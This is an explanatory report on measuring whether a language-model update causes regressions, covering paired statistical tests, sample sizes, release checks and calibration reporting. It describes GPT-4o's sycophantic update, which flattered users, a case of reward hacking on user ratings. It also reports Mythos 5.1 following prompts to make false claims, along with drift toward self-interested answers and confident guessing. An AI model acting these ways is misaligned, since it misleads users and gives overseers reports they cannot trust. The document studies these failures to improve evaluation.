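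Real updates can lose far more. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Upgrading from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6 per cent of the earlier correct judgments. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another.

To test whether the one-point rise is more than chance, the developer needs only the 110 items on which the two versions differ. If the versions are equally good, each of these items is as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the two counts:

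z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost) = (60 − 50) / √110 ≈ 0.95

This rise is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, so it could be noise. A fair coin tossed 110 times splits at least as unevenly as 60 to 50 about 39 per cent of the time.

Pairing the answers makes the comparison more precise, because many items are easy for both versions or hard for both. In the example, the difference has a standard error of 1.05 points. If the developer had only the two averages and treated them as independent, the standard error would be 1.77 points, and the developer would need nearly three times as many items to reach the same precision as pairing.

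In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used an exact form of this test to check whether compression had damaged a model. In two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, about 9 per cent of the results changed. One version scored 0.79 points below the original, a clear loss on 25,282 questions, while the other scored 0.04 points above it. The number of changed results therefore doesn't show whether a model has become worse overall, because gains can offset losses.

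### How many items a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items. With one answer per item from each version, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / d²

- d is the smallest difference that the developer wants to detect, here 0.01.
- v is the variance of the change per item, counting a gain as 1, a loss as −1 and no change as 0. In the example it is 0.11 − 0.01², or almost exactly 0.11.
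- 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d.

The developer would need about 8,600 items. With only 1,000, the smallest difference the developer could reliably detect is 2.9 points. The next table gives the number of items needed in other cases.

| Answers that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
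|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 11% | 8,600 | 2,200 | 950 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

Preference tuning that rewrites many answers is therefore harder to assess than a small adjustment, even if the average changes by the same amount.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing test items that the old model always or never solves. This nearly halved MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and kept 86 to 89 per cent of the items whose results changed after compression. Removing items this way is riskier for preference tuning, which could damage an ability the old model had mastered, because the items it always solved are the ones that would show the loss.

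### Running the same version twice

Some of the disagreement between two versions comes from randomness within each one. Suppose the old version always solves 700 of the 1,000 items, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. Its average score is 80 per cent. If we run the test twice on this version, the second run will on average lose 50 of the first run's correct answers and gain 50 others. The negative flip rate is then 6.25 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

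A model's average can easily stay steady while its verdicts on individual items change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at temperature zero, and 1.3 per cent of the results changed. With different hardware or software, up to 2.8 per cent changed.

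A developer should therefore run the old version twice and compare the negative flip rate between those two runs with the rate between the old version and the new one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. He ran 40 model configurations twice on 180 questions about self-interested behavior, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

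Repeated sampling reduces this noise. If each version answers every item K times and the developer averages the results, Miller's variance becomes

v = ω² + (σ²_old + σ²_new) / K

where ω² is the variance of the real changes from item to item, and the two σ² terms are the random variation in each version's answers. Say the random variation accounts for 0.10 of the example's 0.11. With ten answers per item, v falls to about 0.02 and the developer needs about 1,600 items instead of 8,600. The models write more answers in total, but good test items are often scarcer than computing time.

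*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

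Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where its chance was above 50 per cent and always incorrectly where it was below. This triples the variance between questions, which can't be reduced by sampling more answers to each question.

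Repeated sampling also gives a better definition of a lost answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at each question before and after training. They counted a math problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded, but required three successes on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is more likely.

### When the test itself changes

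Error bars don't cover changes to the test setup. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is an example. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post.

| Score | First copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
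| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the technical documentation didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge the change in Astra's rate, which would be about two answers on a 100-item test and 220 on a 10,000-item test.

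Random noise probably doesn't explain the hallucination figures. Both models' rates fell by between 2 and 3 points and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two setups. The gap between the models was fairly steady, at 8.0 points in the first setup and 7.4 in the second. On FrontierMath, by contrast, Astra's lead over Fable doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then fell to 14.6, because only Fable's score changed. A developer who reuses an old version's published score could make the same kind of error, and so should retest both versions under the same conditions.

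### Related questions, calibration and variety

The calculations so far treat every question as independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or one question in ten languages. If a new version misreads a passage, it may get all of that passage's questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages.

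Suppose the 1,000 items in the worked example are five questions on each of 200 passages, and the new version always gains or loses all five together relative to the old one. The test then contains only 200 independent comparisons, and the standard error rises from 1.05 to 2.3 points. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) accounts for this by counting each family of related questions once in its paired test.

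ECE has no simple formula for its standard error, so the bootstrap is more convenient:

1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate both versions' ECE on this same set of items, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

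If the items come in groups, the developer should draw whole groups. The interval needs some care, because small samples inflate ECE most when a model is almost perfectly calibrated. If a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident after tuning, the measured rise will therefore tend to be slightly too small. The Brier score is a plain average over items, so it doesn't have this problem, and the developer can use the ordinary paired standard error.

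To compare variety, the developer should calculate one score per prompt for each version and resample whole prompts. Resampling individual answers with replacement would create duplicates that look like lost variety. With 16 answers per prompt, one pair in 16 would on average be two copies of the same answer, which would lower the average distance between answers by about 6 per cent.

### Testing many abilities at once

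A developer who checks 40 abilities at the 5 per cent level should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87 per cent.

Holm's correction limits this chance to 5 per cent. The developer sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on. The developer stops at the first one that fails. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of reported differences below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that handles pairing, grouped questions and such corrections.

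Kübler and colleagues conclude that their method can confidently detect a drop of only 0.3 points. Their example is a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, whose drop has a p-value of 0.025 when they pool all the questions. But they tested 13 compressed models, and Holm's correction would require a p-value below about 0.007 at this one's rank. The evidence for this drop is therefore weak, although several larger drops easily pass the correction.

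Combining all the tests into one avoids the need for a correction but can hide a loss in a single ability. Kübler and colleagues also use a test based on the worst benchmark result, which accounts for how bad the worst of several results could look by chance. For one compressed model, pooling the questions gave little evidence of a loss (p = 0.21), while the worst-result test gave stronger evidence (p = 0.014).

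Repeated comparisons during development cause similar errors. In an experiment on automatic prompt editing, *TAME* (2026) accepted every edit that raised the score on a small sample, and 45 per cent of the accepted edits brought no real gain. In seven of ten runs, performance at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier level. Requiring each edit to improve the score by at least one standard error prevented every fall of that size. Requiring two standard errors did too, but led to a slightly lower final score.

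### No worse than a set margin

A small, noisy test will rarely find a significant difference, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence that a new version has kept its abilities. A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence: the developer chooses the largest acceptable loss before the test, then checks that the confidence interval for the change in score excludes any larger loss.

In the worked example, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is 1.0 − 1.645 × 1.05, or about −0.7 points. The new version passes if the margin is 1 point but fails if it is half a point. So the developer can be fairly confident that average accuracy hasn't fallen by a full point, even though the test can't show that it has risen. But the test covers only average accuracy, so the 50 lost answers need a separate limit.

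*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares two rules for deciding whether to release a new version. Suppose the new version is really 20 points worse, the developer will tolerate a loss of 5, and the standard error is 10. This version gets through 56 per cent of the time if the developer blocks a release only after detecting harm, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time if the developer requires evidence that the loss is no more than 5 points.

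Correcting for many tests makes the first rule even more lenient, because the developer then needs stronger evidence to block a new version. The second rule needs no correction if the new version has to pass every test, since a damaged version would have to pass the test it should fail. However, this requirement can also reject good versions. One with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of 40 independent tests would almost never pass them all, so each test needs many items. At the example's rate of disagreement, even a single test with a one-point margin needs about 6,800 items to give an equally good version an 80 per cent chance of passing.

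One margin for the overall average isn't enough. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had a language model rate answers on a seven-point scale. One method of speeding up a model lowered ratings by 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 points on multi-step mathematics.

The result also applies only to the settings in the test. In his later study of behavioral drift, Kaplan used SFT to train Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With written reasoning on, which is the default, the model gave acceptable answers about self-interest 1.2 points less often than after training on good advice alone, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points, so a developer who tested only the default setting would have missed almost all of the change.

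### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If developers could tell which answers an update had made worse, they could send those requests to the old model instead. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would identify these answers in six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger. The other five updates involved instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study compares whole releases, so the worse answers may result from any part of training.

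Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of these five updates and six benchmarks, but every update lost some correct answers.

| Test | Correct answers lost | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | New model's confidence |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29–47% | New model's confidence |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3–24% | Usually new model's confidence |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5–55% | Change in likelihood, for three of five updates |
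| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | Change in likelihood, most often |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | Change in likelihood, most often |

The worst case was Mistral's update from version 0.2 to 0.3. The new version got 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old one had solved wrong, while average accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Some of the multiple-choice losses are less serious than they look. The models did only a little better than chance on GPQA, and a new version that guesses among four options will miss three quarters of the questions its predecessor guessed correctly.

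Sheng and Lu measured each signal by the chance that it ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one. Low confidence in the new model did this 82 to 85 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, but only 57 to 68 per cent of the time on MATH. On MATH, adding the change in the likelihood of the new model's answer between the two versions raised the figure by 5 to 8 points for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. A related signal, the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities, gave similar results. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works well when an answer is a single choice, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

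These figures cover only items that the old version had answered correctly, which a developer usually can't identify in everyday use. When Sheng and Lu included all the items, the figure for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59 and 63 per cent. The figure for the change in likelihood fell less in some cases, such as from 80 to 76 per cent in one programming comparison.

They then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of items back to the old model. The table gives the share of lost answers that each signal recovered. Choosing items at random would recover about 10 per cent.

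| Update and test | Using confidence | Using a comparison of versions | Accuracy change with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Accuracy barely moved in the first two cases because the old model also gave wrong answers to items the new one had solved. The gain in the third amounts to three programming problems, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results. The method also requires running both models. For now, this kind of fallback is interesting but not a dependable way to protect users. Developers can instead try to prevent losses during training, for example by teaching the new version to imitate the old one's outputs.

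### Finding losses nobody thought to test

All of these methods need a test for the ability in question. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for differences without choosing them in advance:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and have both versions answer each prompt.
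2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two versions differ.
3. Give that description to another language model, along with new answers from the same group. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other, without knowing which version wrote it.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the groups.

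The third step matters most because a language model can describe a plausible difference between almost any two sets of texts. A description is kept only if it helps identify which version wrote answers that weren't used to produce the description.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona at least once in every run, and on average 65 per cent of the unrelated prompt groups revealed it. A persona is a fairly obvious change, though, and preference tuning may have much subtler effects.

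The case studies are a harder test. In one, the researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, some of them connected with Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but the new method found that the edited model often digressed to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. In another, Llama 2 7B had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed the check, but about 10 of 50 did when the prompts asked the models to complete texts about people and other subjects. The altered model more often left these texts unfinished or got facts wrong, although the effect was mild.

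Each description cost about 9 cents to produce and check, so a laboratory could easily afford to run the search on the checkpoints before and after preference tuning. Pope and colleagues didn't include such a pair. The search can miss rare failures and anything the prompts don't bring out. A description that passes the check may also combine several differences, only some of them accurate, and a difference in style would pass as easily as a loss of ability. The laboratory would still have to write a proper test for each suspected loss.

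In the third step, the second model also judges one answer at a time, so it could detect lost variety only indirectly, for instance if the new version keeps telling a particular joke. A developer could adapt this step by showing the second model several of one version's answers to the same prompt, but would still need to test calibration separately.

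## Deciding whether to release the new version

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions, and confirmed people's doubts and anger. Most of the results from OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good.

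### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

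OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how changing them can make tuning favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer is 0.14 behind overall. If the main reward's weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer is 0.02 ahead, even though its scores on both rewards are the same.

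Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of safety and of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts also tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in a trial. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

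The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a model tuned on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in the trial, a form of reward hacking that a second measure of user approval can't expose. Trials are also short. OpenAI wrote in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

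Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases directly.

The incident isn't evidence that preference tuning damages reasoning or calibration. OpenAI reported no loss of either and gave no calibration scores, and ECE barely changed in Sahoo's later experiment with a reward for agreement. But the same kind of process could easily miss a loss of calibration or variety, because a user who rates one answer at a time can't see either loss.

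### A release check in four steps

A laboratory can run its cheapest tests often and its most expensive ones only on versions it might release.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick measures on every checkpoint | Large changes in confidence, variety, reasoning or distance from the reference model | Small losses, and abilities outside the test set | About 2,300 answers per checkpoint |
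| Margins fixed in advance | The temptation to excuse a loss once the results are in | Any ability without a margin | Staff time, and some difficult arguments |
| Full comparison with the old version | Losses of a point or two in the abilities tested | Effects of long use, and abilities nobody tested | Tens of thousands of answers per ability |
| Monitoring after release | Problems with real prompts, memory and long conversations | Mistakes that users don't notice | Some users meet the problem first |

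For the quick measures, a developer might use 500 multiple-choice questions to track confidence and accuracy, 16 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts to track variety, and 200 problems with newly invented rules to track reasoning. A rise in average confidence with no rise in accuracy is an early sign of overconfidence. Measuring distance from the reference model takes almost no extra computation during RLHF, because the KL penalty already requires it. This distance can show that a run has moved the model unusually far, but not which ability has changed.

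These small tests are imprecise. If 11 per cent of answers change between two checkpoints, a 200-problem test can reliably detect only falls of about 6.6 points or more. Some false alarms are also likely with four measures on each of 20 checkpoints. After an alarm, the developer should test that checkpoint on more problems before stopping the run. The saved checkpoints are still useful, because the developer can go back to an earlier one if the damage grew late in tuning.

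The developer should base each margin on how a loss would affect users. If an assistant answers a million factual questions a day, a one-point fall in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong answers a day. An agent that asks for help when its confidence is low needs a strict limit on calibration error, while a story-writing tool needs a strict limit on lost variety. The developer should also limit the total loss relative to one fixed older version, because five successive versions could each lose 0.9 points and pass a one-point margin against the previous version, for a total loss of 4.5 points.

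Laboratories also need a rule for handling expert testers' concerns. At OpenAI, testers were uneasy about the new version of GPT-4o while the numbers were favourable, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much the testers' unease should count. A laboratory could decide that if two testers independently report the same concern, someone must write a test for it before release. That rule might have led OpenAI to test GPT-4o for sycophancy before releasing the new version.

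The full comparison takes the most effort. If detecting a one-point change takes 8,600 items, running the old version twice and the new one once requires about 25,800 answers for a single ability. A program can generate 8,600 problems with invented rules, but good questions in medicine or law are much scarcer, so the developer may have to accept a wider margin in those fields.

Real requests can reveal problems that test questions don't. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports simulating the new model's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could use the same approach to compare the confidence and variety of the old and new models' answers to real prompts, although most of these prompts have no answer key for checking accuracy. OpenAI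 cautions that its employees' requests differ from those of outside users.

The comparison should also adjust for answer length, so that the new version can't score higher just by writing more. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. After this adjustment, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Their answers were nearly the same length, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

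A developer can limit the harm from a flawed version by releasing it to a small share of users first. For ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, even 1 per cent would have been about 5 million people. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update for two days after the full release, then took about another day to return to the old version. A developer can switch back faster by keeping the old version ready to run.

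Complaints can point to problems that benchmarks miss. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it came second on one independent index. But developers who tried it complained of instability, poor communication and more hallucination, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Such reports don't establish how often a problem occurs, and users won't complain about a confident mistake they never notice. A model's developer should therefore keep testing the live product with a private set of questions whose answers are known.

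### When the new version fails a check

Retraining is the most thorough response, but only if the developer changes whatever caused the loss in reasoning or calibration. That could mean correcting a reward that favours confident answers or adding broader data to a narrow set of examples. Retraining can also cause new losses, so the developer has to repeat the whole check on the retrained model.

Correcting the model afterwards is much quicker. Temperature scaling can reduce general overconfidence, and averaging the weights from before and after tuning can recover some lost accuracy. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, takes only hours. OpenAI used such a change to substantially reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy on the Sunday after release, but still withdrew the model update the next day. A prompt change is a reasonable emergency measure, but the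 developer has to test it like any other change because it affects every conversation.

The developer can also keep the old version for the tasks it does better. This is simplest when whole products or types of request can be separated, since no known signal reliably identifies which individual answers an update has made worse. It means paying to run two models, and the older one may still have faults that the update fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a related arrangement in which safety filters pass some of Fable's requests to other Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, this slightly worsened results on several measures of behavior.

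The last option is to release the version and disclose the loss. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, which was honest less often than other recent Claude models on 904 prompts that pushed the model to contradict its own stated beliefs. Anthropic explains that the model more often follows system prompts that ask for false claims it considers fairly harmless, such as that the moon landing was faked. This explanation is more useful to a business that writes its own system prompts than a vague warning about "reduced honesty" would have been.

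Releasing the new version and disclosing the loss makes most sense when the loss is small, affects a known kind of request, and comes with gains that users want. Disclosure is a poor response to lost calibration in a general assistant, because most users never read the documentation and couldn't tell which confident answers to doubt.

### What system cards reported in 2026

Developers describe a model's tests and risks in its system card. The 2026 cards compare new models with their predecessors in many areas but contain very little about calibration.

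OpenAI tested Astra for hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. But questions that the earlier models answered correctly were unlikely to be included, so the test can't measure how many of them Astra gets wrong. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra if GPT-5.6 Sol wrote many of the reported answers. The hallucination section includes no calibration score and no error rate that would have blocked the release.

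Anthropic used a broader test, AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and lets a model decline to answer. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5, but the difference is within the margin of error. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

A net score of 0.57 could mean 70 right and 13 wrong answers out of 100, or 78 right and 21 wrong. Anthropic's card includes the breakdown. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If everything else stayed the same, the additional answers from Mythos 5.1 must have been right about half the time. Those answers could be acceptable if the model marked them as guesses, but harmful if it sounded certain. The card's section on hallucination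 has no confidence figures that would show which it did.

Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also make it look better than it is. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the previous release, reports that Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. By that account, the model Anthropic used for comparison already guessed too readily.

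*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic concluded from a biology exercise that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This meant that it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. The warning is useful to researchers, but it is a judgment about the model's work, not a comparison of its confidence with its accuracy.

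Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model reports, including Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They note that releases after GPT-4 stopped including them. Neither of the September 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic gives hallucination results for the checkpoints before and after preference tuning, so readers can't tell which training stage caused a change.

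### Whether calibration should be a condition of release

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration should be a standard criterion for every model. If two models are both right 90 per cent of the time, but only one is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, that model can be much more useful. An agent may use confidence to decide whether to act or ask for help, and researchers use it to choose training data. When one model judges another's answers, poor calibration can also distort the rankings.

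Some researchers propose that every benchmark result and leaderboard include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing score as a gap in the method. They argue that developers improve what they measure, so training will keep damaging calibration until developers measure it. That prediction is too strong, because in *ConfidenceBench* Claude Sonnet's calibration improved over three versions, although Anthropic published no calibration score for the last of them. Developers may be measuring calibration privately, or other changes may have improved it.

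Reporting a score is a much smaller demand than refusing to release a model that does badly on it, and there are good reasons to hesitate over the second:

- Token probabilities and stated confidence can give opposite results, so a version might pass or fail depending on the measure.
- A developer could meet a limit on ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, which helps nobody.
- Nobody has an agreed way to measure calibration for long, open-ended answers, so a strict rule could push developers to concentrate on short test questions.
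- Blocking a version also delays its improvements, and users stay with the old version's faults in the meantime.

These objections are weak arguments against publishing the scores, but they do suggest that a limit should depend on the product. If a medical tool displays a percentage next to each diagnosis, its developer should block a version whose percentages have become unreliable. A developer of a general assistant could publish scores for both token-based and stated confidence where possible, and block a release only if the measure that users see gets much worse.

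### What outsiders can detect

People outside the laboratory can usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used OpenAI's interface to compare the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. In the most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

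Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test had contained only prime numbers. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both would have scored near 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. The study also reported a large fall in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running but didn't make the program wrong. They concluded that the model's behavior had changed, which isn't the same as losing a capability. Such a change can still break a customer's software, but the customer can often fix it with a new prompt or a few lines of code.

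Dima and colleagues developed a cheaper way to notice a change, without any benchmark. They ask a model for many texts, such as invented reviews and news stories, and measure features of each one, including its emotional tone and range of vocabulary. For each feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares two sets of texts:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

- F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first set whose value for the feature is x or lower, and F₂(x) is the same share for the second set.
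- D is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of x.

With 1,000 texts in each set, a gap of about 0.061 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Testing 20 features requires a stricter threshold, and the correction that Dima and colleagues describe would raise the required gap to about 0.082.

One study reports that simple features can tell language models apart. But the five OpenAI models in the study ranged from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and these probably differ far more than two checkpoints from before and after preference fine-tuning. A significant gap also shows only that the texts changed, not that they got worse. The vocabulary measures are calculated for each text separately, so they would miss a model that uses a wide range of words but tells the same story every time.

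Outsiders can run many of the tests that a laboratory would use to check whether a model has become worse. Measuring accuracy, stated confidence, agreement among samples and variety requires only the model's answers. But they usually can't see the reward, the distance from the reference model or the checkpoints between training stages, and some interfaces don't provide token probabilities. Repeated tests can therefore show that a product has lost calibration, but not that preference tuning caused the loss.

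The interface can also affect the answers a tester sees. During the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI changed the system prompt one day and the model the next, so someone testing ChatGPT that week could have seen the behavior change twice although the weights changed only once. Someone who tests Claude Fable 5.1 on biology may receive some answers from another model, because the safety filters can redirect those requests. Outsiders should save every answer with its date, choose a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and test it twice before comparing it with the next version.
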